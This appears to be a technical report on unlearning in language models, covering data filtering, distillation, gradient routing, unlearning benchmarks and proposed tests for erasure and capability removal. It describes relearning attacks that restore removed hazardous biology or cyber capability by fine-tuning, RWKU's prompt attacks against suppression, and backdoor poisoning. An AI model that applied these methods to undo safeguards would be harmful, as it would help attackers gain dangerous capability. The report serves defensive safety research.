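Capability removal depends on how much dangerous capability an attacker can recover with a given amount of data, computing and expert time, so these results are hard to summarise as "removed" or "not removed". Let c(k) be the least of these resources that an attacker needs to bring the model up to capability level k, and c₀(k) the least needed to reach k without the model. Removal succeeds at a dangerous level k if c(k) is close to c₀(k), so that the model saves the attacker almost nothing, or if c(k) exceeds the resources that the threat model assumes the attacker has. After RMU, c(k) stays small for nearly everything that the original model could do.

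How much a filtered model helps an attacker depends on what they would otherwise start with. An attacker who would have to train a model from random weights needs much less training if they start from a filtered one, which has already learned grammar, chemistry and general biology. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) measures this saving. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained with most documents about the programming language Rust filtered out, and the documents were then added back. The model caught up with a fraction of the Rust text that a model starting from random weights needed. Filtering therefore can't force an attacker to do as much training as they would from scratch. But if the attacker could download an equally good general model elsewhere, the filtered one saves them no training.

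The curve also has to describe the best attack at each budget, which a tester may not have found. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a model whose weights are independent of the hazardous data but which can recover the capability in one training step. Such a model would meet Deeb and Roger's strict definition, under which the weights contain no information about the removed facts. It could still recover the capability quickly because general knowledge and the way the weights respond to training also affect how fast a model learns.

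The same paper challenges the *Deep Ignorance* results. It reports that changing how an unfiltered model's weights encode what it computes (its parameterisation) reproduces the apparent resistance of a filtered model with little compute. Slow relearning may therefore partly reflect how the weights respond to one training recipe. The paper concludes that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance once a tester allows for this. The objection doesn't affect the finding that filtered models lack the knowledge to begin with, but it means that the figure of 305 million tokens applies to particular attacks and isn't a guaranteed minimum.

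### Copying behaviour into a fresh model

Filtering requires the developer to label all the training data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to avoid this, and first tested what a model's outputs can reveal. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. The English-only model was their oracle, a model trained with all the unwanted material filtered out. It resembles the retrained reference, except that it lacks a whole capability instead of one person's records.

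Lee and colleagues then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's next-word probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly. When they were then trained on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model's weights relearned it quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the oracle. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

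Both students would pass a test that compares only outputs, such as TOFU's forget quality. The experiment is strong evidence against using such tests for open-weight models, since the first student matched the ideal reference far more closely than any practical unlearning method could.

Training a student on another model's outputs is called distillation. A developer without an oracle can first suppress the knowledge with a cheap method such as RMU, then distil the suppressed model into one with random weights. The student copies the suppressed behaviour without inheriting the weights that encode the knowledge. To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of replacing them, a method they call UNDO:

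θ = (1 − α)θₛ + αβN

Here θₛ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise and β sets its scale. Raising α from 0 towards 1 wipes out more of the old weights, and distillation then repairs the model. More damage slowed relearning but required more computing for the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computing needed for retraining and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

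UNDO did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. It again slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. For the developer of a leading model, the cost of UNDO would be much closer to that of full retraining than to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

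### Filtering words instead of documents

Another drawback of filtering out whole documents is that it discards harmless text, such as the rest of a news report that contains one dangerous passage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. The developer either replaces the flagged tokens with a placeholder or leaves them in place but doesn't train the model to predict them. Rathi and Radford tested this on models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

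The placeholder version of the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did, for the same loss of performance on medicine.

Token filtering's advantage over document filtering was much smaller after an attack. It looked more than 200 times as effective before fine-tuning, but was about nine times as resistant afterwards. Compared with RMU, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens against the placeholder method, and 1.5 times as many against document filtering, to restore the largest model's medical ability to the unfiltered level. Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that restored each model fastest, which makes this a fairer estimate than a test with one fixed recipe.

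### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A filter also fails where the labels are wrong, because the model learns from any dangerous text that slips through. Shilov and colleagues address this with selective gradient masking, which lets the model learn the dangerous material but reserves a small part of each layer for it. To remove biology, they treated the training text in three ways:

- On text labelled as biology, training changes only the reserved part.
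- On text labelled as harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual.

After training, the developer sets the parameters in the reserved part to zero. Unlabelled biology text does little harm, because training on it also mostly updates the part that already specialises in biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this with Spanish in a small bilingual model of 64 million parameters. When 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

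Their larger model had 254 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted the biology part, an attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to make the model match one trained on everything, compared with 13 million after RMU. That is about two thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training text. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5–6%.

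Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a joint project of AE Studio and Anthropic. GRAM adds a small extra module to each layer for each sensitive subject. The subjects in the main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialised code, the programming language Lisp. Text on virology always trains the virology modules, and in that experiment it also trained the shared part of the model half the time. The developer can later switch each subject's modules on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Approved users and the public can then use different versions without the developer having to train two models.

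Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering at every size. They measured removal with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the same text equally well, so a lower ratio means better removal. GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the ratio on forbidden subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

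*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) develops this approach further by moving hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", the separate modules that many large models already contain.

### Why the results don't fit on one scale

The table shows how each team tested relearning.

| Approach | Largest model (parameters) | Material removed | Relearning result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Substantial resistance up to 305 million tokens |
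| Distillation (UNDO) | 2 billion | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | Slower than the same unlearning methods without distillation |
| Token filtering | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | Wikipedia biology | 92 million tokens to reach the unfiltered level |
| GRAM | 5 billion | Four specialised subjects | About as resistant as filtering, after 0.5 million tokens |

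The last column can't be used to rank the methods. GRAM's attacker had about 1/600 as much data as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary, and expect that a larger budget would restore some of the capability even after filtering. The result for medicine, thirteen times RMU's figure, also can't be compared with the 92 million tokens of Wikipedia biology, because the models and subjects differ.

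Even within one experiment, models that take the same number of steps to recover a capability can differ in how safe they are. The model trained with selective gradient masking and the one trained with the stricter of Shilov and colleagues' two filters both took 350 steps of further training to reach the unfiltered model's level in biology. The masked model had recovered less over the first 150 steps, so it was safer against an attacker with little data.

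The developer also has to weigh resistance against the method's drawbacks. Roland and colleagues list eight competing objectives, including general performance, training cost and memory, and conclude that no single metric can combine them. The developer of a hosted service might accept weaker resistance to keep full performance on harmless biology, while a developer who plans to publish the weights might not.

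None of these experiments shows how the methods would work in a leading model. Developers already filter some training data, but the four alternatives remain experimental. Roland and colleagues don't know how GRAM would interact with the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

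### Missing documents and missing capabilities

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are retrained references for the documents that the filter excluded, so they satisfy the erasure condition perfectly for those documents. They may still fail the criterion for capability removal.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a fact may be traceable to particular documents, but a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of which are harmless on their own. If a developer removes every description of a software attack but leaves the model's knowledge of programming intact, a model that reasons well enough may work out the attack for itself. Removing the programming knowledge as well would make the model useless to programmers.

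Barez and colleagues argue this without an experiment of their own, and the evidence so far is mixed. The filtered models' chance-level scores on WMDP suggest they couldn't reconstruct the missing facts. But each WMDP question covers one piece of knowledge, and the models were fairly small and lacked the later training that makes a model good at long reasoning. The objection should be stronger for more capable models.

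Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, leaving out every story in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit". The model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training, because most of what it needed was in the other stories. Predicting a children's story is far easier than designing a pathogen, but in both cases a model trained without the labelled documents still learns whatever it can from the rest of the data.

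O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering should work best for precise scientific knowledge, because it comes from a small share of documents. Filtering has not reliably prevented tendencies such as producing toxic language, which require no precise knowledge. By the same reasoning, filtering may work better for a rare laboratory technique than for hacking, much of which extends ordinary programming.

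A model can fail the erasure condition yet do better at capability removal than one trained only on filtered text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text but interrupted the training with steps that made medical text less likely. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical research to bring such a model to the level of an unfiltered one as filtering alone required. This extra resistance comes from the influence of the unwanted text, which erasure is supposed to eliminate. It may depend on the attacker's training recipe, as the criticism of *Deep Ignorance* suggests. If the resistance holds up, a model that never encountered the material is the best result for erasure but not for capability removal.

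### What an open model adds to what already exists

OpenAI used a more practical standard before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of dangerous capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. The second question compares the model with others an attacker could already use, so the answer can be reassuring even if the model knows a good deal of dangerous biology.

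For the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on most of OpenAI's biology tests and about as well on a set of outside tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology overall, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add only a little to what was already available. They had not fine-tuned the competing models in the same way, so they probably overestimated the difference.

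OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. The halving had no visible effect, as the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. Wallace and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, because an attacker may not gain much by adding the biology text back.

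METR (2025), an evaluation group, reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the thresholds for the High level. Without them, outsiders could compare gpt-oss with other open models but couldn't check how far it was from the level OpenAI considers dangerous.

The assessment also left out attackers who don't have to pay for the retraining. METR's example is a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download those weights and get the added capability.

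## The 2026 proposal to narrow the word "unlearning"

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for retraining a model without one employee's email, for teaching it to reply "I don't know" to questions about her, and for scrambling its activations whenever a user mentions viruses. In a position paper for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, Yoon and colleagues argue that the word should cover only retraining without the data and methods that produce nearly the same result with less compute.

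The word would then cover only the erasure of a precisely specified forget set. They write the condition, with room for a small difference from the retrained reference, as

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

where Dist is any reasonable measure of the distance between the two distributions of models, and τ is the largest distance allowed. The ε and δ of certified removal are one way to fill this in. A distance may also compare only what the models do, which is a weak spot in the definition, because it would let through the student model that matched its reference's outputs but quickly relearned Korean. Yoon and colleagues partly guard against this by recommending that testers also try to recover the lost material through further training.

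Their main reason for the narrow meaning is that a forget set specifies what must be removed, while other requests leave this to someone's judgement. For example, a request to forget that Paris is the capital of France doesn't specify whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them, or the films based on them. Choosing a forget set also takes judgement, as the employee's quoted messages showed, but the standard is fixed once someone has chosen it.

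### Five other uses of the word

Yoon and colleagues sort the other uses into five categories, which can overlap. The last column of the table gives hypothetical model responses to a question about the former employee's job title.

| Category | What the developer does | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood suppression | Makes the answers in the forget set less probable, as in gradient ascent and NPO | A different title, or broken text |
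| Representation obfuscation | Distorts the model's activations, as in RMU, or pushes it towards giving every next word the same probability | Incoherent text |
| Knowledge editing | Makes a replacement answer more probable and penalises changes elsewhere | The replacement title |
| Behavioural refusal | Makes a fixed refusal more probable | "I don't know" |
| Inference-time intervention | Leaves the weights alone and filters or alters prompts and outputs | An apology from the filter |

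The retrained reference would probably give her title correctly, and none of the five methods aims at that answer. Yoon and colleagues show this with formulas. Gradient ascent, for example, minimises the average over the forget set of

log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

where x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the old answer. Refusal training minimises the negative of the same sum, with the tokens of "I don't know" in place of the old answer. The retrained model doesn't appear in any of the formulas, so a method can do perfectly by its own objective without getting closer to the reference.

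The categories are less helpful in the pathogen case. Yoon and colleagues say they group the work by intent, but the category names mostly describe techniques, and a developer could use any of the five to make a model less helpful to an attacker. Someone who knows that the developer chose obfuscation over refusal still doesn't know how hard it would be for an attacker to undo it.

### What MUSE measures

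Yoon and colleagues also examine what four benchmarks reward. They approve of TOFU's retrained reference but note that two later papers, by Yuan and colleagues and by Wuerkaixi and colleagues, use TOFU without it. Those papers judge forgetting by whether the model still reproduces the old answer, so a model that refuses every question about an author scores well. WMDP also lacks a retrained reference, and Yoon and colleagues class it as a measure of capability suppression.

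MUSE comes closer to their standard. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on BBC news articles or Harry Potter material, then tried to remove part of what the models had learned. For news, the forget and retain sets were different articles. For Harry Potter, the forget set was the novels and the retain set was a fan encyclopedia, so the model had to lose the books but keep facts about their world. MUSE has six criteria, three for the data owner and three for the developer.

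| Criterion | How MUSE scores it | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| No verbatim memorisation | Gives the model the start of a passage and measures word overlap between its continuation and the original | Erasure, if the target is the reference's score; otherwise only suppression |
| No knowledge memorisation | Measures word overlap between the model's answers about the forget set and the correct ones | The same |
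| No privacy leakage | Compares membership inference on the changed model and on the reference | Erasure |
| Utility | Measures word overlap on questions about the retain set | All three |
| Scalability | Repeats the tests with forget sets of up to 3.3 million tokens | All three |
| Sustainability | Repeats the tests after each of four successive requests | All three |

The privacy criterion tests whether membership inference can tell forgotten articles from similar articles that the model never processed. The AUC, a standard summary of such attacks, can be read here as the share of pairs in which the forgotten article looks less familiar than the new one. At 0.5, the attack can't tell them apart. The score is

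privacy leakage = (AUC of changed model − AUC of reference) / AUC of reference

On news, the reference had an AUC of 0.47. The original model had an AUC of almost zero and a leakage score of −99.8%, because the articles it had trained on nearly always looked more familiar than unseen ones. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set scored +108.1%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. The forgotten articles now looked so unfamiliar that an attacker could pick them out as easily as before.

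Lee and colleagues treat lower scores on the two memorisation criteria as better, even when they fall below the reference's. On news data, the retrained reference scored 20.8 out of 100 for verbatim overlap and 33.1 for question answering, although it had never trained on the forgotten articles. Plain gradient ascent scored zero on both, but it also scored zero on the retain set, so the model was useless. NPO with a penalty for changing its predictions on the retain set had a verbatim score of 26.9, which is much closer to the reference than zero is, but its leakage score was −95.8%, hardly better than before the treatment.

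A model can therefore match the reference on one criterion and be far from it on another. Plain gradient ascent had the best privacy score on news, at 5.2%, just outside the ±5% that MUSE accepts. Someone who saw only that score might think this method had erased the data most successfully, even though it wrecked the model.

MUSE doesn't test updating, because it has no new facts for the model to learn. It is also a weak test of capability removal, because it doesn't include attempts to restore the lost material. Its last two criteria would still be useful for testing both. Performance on the retain set fell as the forget set grew and as requests accumulated, much as long series of edits damaged models in the editing experiments.

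### What RWKU measures

TOFU and MUSE first teach a model something and then remove it. *RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) instead targets knowledge that models already have. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, and gave the developer only a name and the original model. They argue that finding every training passage about such a person is very difficult, and that giving sensitive text back to the model could leak it again. They therefore have the model write its own passages about the person and apply existing unlearning methods to those.

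| Test | What it contains | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 3,268 sentences based on Wikipedia, each with a gap | Suppression only |
| Questions | 2,879 questions about the 200 people | Suppression only |
| Attacks | 6,984 prompts of nine kinds | Closest to capability removal in a hosted model |
| Membership inference | Four methods, applied to passages about the person and to unrelated ones | Relevant to erasure, but with no reference to compare against |
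| Neighbouring facts | 11,379 fill-in-the-blank items and questions on related topics | All three, and updating most directly |
| General ability | Separate tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency | All three |

Some of the attacks order the model to answer, add an encouraging ending to the question, or ask the model to play an expert. Others offer a choice of answers, reverse the question so that the person is the answer, or replace names with aliases. The rest supply background information, show an example answer, or switch to French, German or Spanish. Some of these prompts help the model guess, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it remembered. A retrained reference model would show how much guessing contributes, but RWKU has no forget set of training records, so such a model can't be made for it.

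Refusal training worked much better on questions than on fill-in-the-blank sentences. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it reduced word overlap with the right answers from 76.4 to 13.4 for questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 for fill-in-the-blank sentences, because the model had learned to refuse prompts that looked like questions. The refusals also spread to questions about neighbouring facts, where overlap fell from 85.3 to 45.6.

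This model got its lowest overall score on the forget tests when an instruction in the prompt told it to behave as if it had forgotten the person. Word overlap on questions fell to 1.9 without any change to the weights. Such an instruction is useful for someone who wants a hosted chatbot to stop discussing a person, but it erases nothing. The low score therefore supports Yoon and colleagues' view that RWKU tests how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

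RWKU and MUSE even interpret membership inference differently. RWKU treats a higher loss on passages about the forgotten person as better. A higher loss means that the model assigns the text a lower probability. In one run, gradient ascent raised this loss from 226.7 to 1,640.9. Under MUSE's approach, a rise like that could mean that the method had gone too far.

Jin and colleagues chose people as targets partly because they thought this would make the boundary of the forgotten knowledge clear, but their own example suggests that drawing the boundary still takes judgment. They reasonably decided that forgetting Stephen King should remove a model's knowledge of who wrote *The Shining* but not of who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

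### A skill learned from data used without permission

An unlearning method can score perfectly on questions about the forget set and still leave in place some of what the model learned from that data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems) written by another company's model. The other company demands their removal. The developer's model may have memorised some of the solutions, but it has also become better at mathematics in general, an improvement called a derived capability.

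Suppose the model solves 60% of new problems, and a model retrained without the traces would solve 45%. For the traces to count as erased, the model must lose the memorised solutions and its score on new problems must fall to about 45%. If the developer only trains the model to refuse every problem in the forget set, the model can still solve 60% of new ones, and the developer keeps most of what it gained from the traces. If the score falls to 30%, the model has also lost mathematics that it learned from permitted data.

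Developers may not like this, because it makes a useful product worse, but Yoon and colleagues accept that consequence. A method designed to preserve a skill that came from the forget set may be valuable, but it isn't erasure. Under capability removal, by contrast, 45% would not be the target. If the skill were designing pathogens instead of solving equations, the developer would want the score as low as possible, whichever data had taught the skill.

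In practice, it is hard to determine that the right score is 45%. If the developer added the traces late in training, a copy of the model saved just before then is a reasonable substitute for the reference, though the developer would have to repeat any later training on it. If the traces were mixed in from the start, such a copy may not exist, and the developer would have to estimate their effect by retraining smaller models.

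Data poisoning provides a similar test. An attacker plants training samples that make a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger, so the harm comes from learned behaviour rather than from text the model might repeat. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which several unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour when given the poisoned samples as the forget set.

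### Objections to the retraining standard

Some researchers think it is enough for a model not to answer. Yoon and colleagues agree when exposure is the only concern, but not when the request is to remove the influence of data. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) add a moral argument based on a state that secretly records its citizens' movements. The citizens could still object to the state having the records, even with a guarantee that nobody would ever use them. Aslam and colleagues argue that a person may object in the same way to a model that encodes information about her, however good its filter is.

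Whether this argument applies depends on the complaint. When GitHub's programming assistant Copilot produced code nearly identical to public code, GitHub added a filter to block exact matches without changing the model. The filter may satisfy a programmer who objects to copying, but it doesn't address the complaint of one who objects to GitHub having trained on the code at all.

A more practical objection is that nobody can retrain a leading model for every request. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can correctly describe what someone asked for even if it is hard to reach. They don't expect researchers to retrain a large model for every paper. Researchers could instead use a stand-in and say what it approximates, or say they are pursuing a different goal.

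Aslam and colleagues think developers are too quick to call retraining impossible. Stability AI removed explicit images from its training data and trained a new version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, from scratch. Its founder confirmed that the company didn't remove the work of artists who had objected to its use. The case shows that cost isn't always the deciding factor, though an image generator due for a new version is easier to retrain than a leading language model. Copies of the earlier version also remained in circulation, and retraining couldn't change that.

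The retrained model may also not be what anyone wants, since it may make up answers or still give the old one. Yoon and colleagues reply that erasure doesn't guarantee that a model will answer truthfully or decline to answer. This is right as a point about definitions, but it leaves people such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen with little reason to ask for erasure. He needs a different remedy, and using "unlearning" more narrowly would at least make that obvious before he asks.

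### Does one method mean one standard?

Two papers from earlier sections treat editing and deletion as the same kind of problem. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li and colleagues describe the model after an edit, f, in terms of the original model, f₀:

f(x) = the new answer, if x is one of the edited questions
f(x) = f₀(x), for every other question

For a deletion, they replace the first line with "f(x) ≠ the old answer". Almost any output meets this condition, including a wrong answer, so they make the target output a refusal, which they treat as an empty answer.

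There is a good practical case for the editing view. Li and colleagues point out that most papers on unlearning don't compare their methods with editing methods, some of which are strong competitors. The editing view also draws attention to the quality of what the model says in place of the erased information. Li and colleagues had the model write a refusal suited to each question, and asked 20 people to rate the answers for trustworthiness and relevance. WISE, an editing method, scored highest for trustworthiness. Someone who runs a chatbot has reason to care about the quality of these answers, which a comparison with a retrained model would not measure.

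But the second line of the definition conflicts with erasure because it requires every other answer to stay as it was in the original model. A model retrained without the forget set would answer some other questions differently, such as the new mathematics problems in the reasoning-traces example. Li and colleagues also name such retraining as the ideal, but a model that satisfied their equations exactly could fail to match the retrained model.

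Luo and colleagues propose a more general formula in *KnowledgeSmith*. Both editing and deletion minimise

L_task(Q⁺) + λ₁ L_pres(Q⁻) + λ₂ R(θ′, θ)

The first term is small when the answers to the questions in Q⁺ are close to a chosen target, which is the corrected fact for an edit and a neutral answer for a deletion. The other two terms penalise changes to the answers to the questions in Q⁻ and changes to the weights. The λ values set the balance between the three terms.

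A developer could adapt this formula to erasure by making the retrained reference's answers the target for both sets of questions. This would require the reference or a good stand-in, and it would remove the neutral answer, which Luo and colleagues use to distinguish deletion from editing. The formula fits capability removal less well because it covers a fixed set of questions and has no term for an attacker who trains the model further.

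So aims that share a method can still need different success criteria, because the formula leaves the target open and each of the three aims has a different target. Ordinary fine-tuning, for example, can teach a model French or teach it to refuse requests, and nobody would judge both by the same test. A common framework is most useful for comparing side effects, since all three aims require the developer to avoid needless damage.

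### Rival vocabularies

Ren and colleagues divide the field differently in their 2025 survey, sorting methods by whether their designers meant to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. They put gradient ascent and NPO under removal because these methods are meant to reverse training. Yoon and colleagues put the same two methods under suppression because their only direct effect is to make certain outputs less likely. Both descriptions are defensible, which suggests that a designer's intention is a poor guide to what a method achieves.

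Ren and colleagues also suggest that data protection law may demand removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. This is often reasonable for a hosted model. Once the weights are public, harmful knowledge becomes the more demanding case, because an attacker can undo the suppression with further training.

Aslam and colleagues distinguish three senses of forgetting by strength. In the strongest, the system never had the information, or has lost it as completely as if it never had. In a weaker sense, it has lost the information, but traces may remain. In the weakest, it still encodes the information but withholds it. They want developers to state which sense they mean and to justify choosing a weaker one.

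The proposal's example of the middle sense is an invented man, Dorian. A model has linked his unusual name to false allegations of fraud from a few deleted forum posts. Unlike the murder story about Holmen, these allegations were in the training data, so retraining without the posts would help him, and the model could still describe him as an entrepreneur and a gardener. For Dorian, stronger forgetting is better. That scale doesn't fit the mayor of Norwick, because a model that had never learned about Ruth Keller couldn't say who held the office before Tom Adair. It is also incomplete for the pathogen, since an attacker can teach an open-weight model something it never knew.

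Triantafillou and colleagues, most of them at Google, published another proposal in April 2026. They agree that the field has confused different problems, but they use the words the other way round. They call the retraining standard "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept, of which the forget set is only a sample. In their example, a model is trained on many circles and a few stars, and the forget set contains two circles and one star. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because it learned about circles from the other circles, but it no longer recognises the star. After unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars. The two goals are the same only when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour.

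In one 2026 proposal, "unlearning" refers only to the retraining standard, and in the other it refers to something else. If both gained followers, the bare word would be harder to interpret than it is now. A compromise is to keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". This is probably safer, because readers who follow either proposal would understand "data unlearning". Yoon and colleagues find the compromise reasonable as long as each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and a standard of comparison. That condition matters because a paper could use the right qualifier and still report only how rarely the model repeats its old answers.

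## A separate test for each aim

Even a more specific label such as "data unlearning" is vague without a test. None of the benchmarks covered so far fully tests any of the three requests, but together they supply most of the parts, which the table combines into one test per request. The combination, the numerical thresholds in the examples and the rule that a model must pass every part are new to this report, and a tester could reasonably choose other thresholds.

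| | Updating | Erasure | Capability removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | The world on a stated date | Several retrained references, or a stated substitute | What an attacker could do without the model |
| Questions | The new answer, its consequences, history and unrelated facts | The forget set, skills it may have taught, and the retain set | Steps of the dangerous task that the attack didn't supply |
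| Threat model | Ordinary users who word questions in many ways | Someone trying to recover the records or detect their influence | Declared access, money, data and expert time |
| Statistic | Share of full answers that are right, for each group | Difference from the reference, with a confidence interval | Best result of any attacker at each level of spending |
| Pass rule | Every group reaches its threshold | The whole interval lies inside the margin, on every measure | No dangerous gain over the baseline anywhere within the budget |

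### Updating: four groups of questions

For the Norwick update, the tester picks a date and writes down what the right answers are on that date. The questions fall into four groups:

- the new answer, such as who the mayor of Norwick is, in many wordings
- its consequences, such as who signs mayoral orders and whether Ruth Keller still holds the office
- history, such as who ran the city five years ago and whom Tom Adair replaced
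- unrelated facts, such as Norwick's river, Keller's birthplace and the mayor of the next town.

The ripple-effect benchmarks already cover consequences and unrelated facts. The scoring follows Yang and colleagues, who had the model write its whole answer and stop on its own. The history group is the main addition. In their September 2026 survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues warn that a tester may mistake a valid historical answer for a failed removal. They want each request to state whether old values may stay in historical records, and for Norwick they must stay. If Keller had never been mayor, the same questions would check that the model doesn't say she was.

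Each group of questions needs its own result. A model that gets everything right except the history questions would average 75% over four equal groups, and that average would hide its complete failure on history. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, similarly registers its statistical tests in advance and treats results on the forget set and the retain set as two separate families, because they measure different things.

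Suppose the developer wants at least 95% of the answers in each group to be right. If the model correctly answers 59 randomly chosen questions from a group, without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that it meets the target. A model that was right only 95% of the time would do this in fewer than one in twenty attempts, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. Fifty-nine rewordings of one question wouldn't be enough, because a model that gets one right will probably get most of the others right too.

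### Erasure: showing that two models match

The erasure test needs a reference model retrained without the data or, as Yoon and colleagues allow, a stated substitute. For example, if the employee's email was used only in fine-tuning, the developer could repeat just that stage without it.

The retrained reference should also repeat the original training stages in order. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then used the same methods to remove one dataset. Loss on a mathematics test differed by more than 20% between orders, and removal was slowest when the forget set had come last. For a simple linear model, they prove that a method using only the forget set can't match the retrained reference for every order. The proof doesn't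 cover methods that also use the retain set, but it gives a reason to test the model that the developer will release, because a pass for one model doesn't carry over to another that learned the same data in a different order.

Comparing a model with a single retrained reference isn't enough, because valid retrainings differ from one another. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, trained a small image classifier and tried to make it forget ten pictures. Most of their tests for any difference from the reference also rejected models retrained from scratch without the pictures, because those models had used half as many training steps or a different batch size. They propose testing whether the changed model is closer to the reference or to the original model. Both retrained models passed this test, and three of the four approximate unlearning methods failed.

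That comparison is a good early check but a weak pass rule, because a model just past the halfway point would pass. An equivalence test is stricter because it requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference from the reference to lie inside a chosen margin. Training several references with different random seeds shows how wide a sensible margin is. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* set its five-point margin this way, after finding that results varied by about three to four points between training runs.

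Suppose a recovery attack recovers 12.5% of the forgotten facts from the changed model and 10% from the reference. With a margin of five percentage points, the result depends on how many questions the tester asked. The intervals below treat all the answers as independent.

| Questions per model | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −9.1 to 14.1 | Equivalence not shown |
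| 400 | −1.2 to 6.2 | Equivalence not shown |
| 1,000 | 0.2 to 4.8 | Pass |

Scarce data makes this test harder to pass but makes high forget quality easier to get. Forget quality is also weak because it depends heavily on which version of the right answer the tester uses, as *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports.

A failed equivalence test leaves open whether two models differ. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) ran equivalence tests on language models after treatment with NPO, comparing them with the originals on retained material. No comparison passed, including one where the scores were 1.0 and 0.979 and the margin was 0.1. Small samples and high variance can cause a test to fail even when two models are nearly the same. One person's records may never yield a thousand independent questions, and then the developer can't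 claim equivalence from this evidence alone.

The tester repeats the comparison on several measures, including membership inference on the employee's messages, questions about her, and tasks her email may have helped the model with, such as drafting replies to customers. The tester also makes the same recovery attempts on both models, with the same data and number of training steps, so that anything the models learn from the attempts doesn't count as recovered knowledge.

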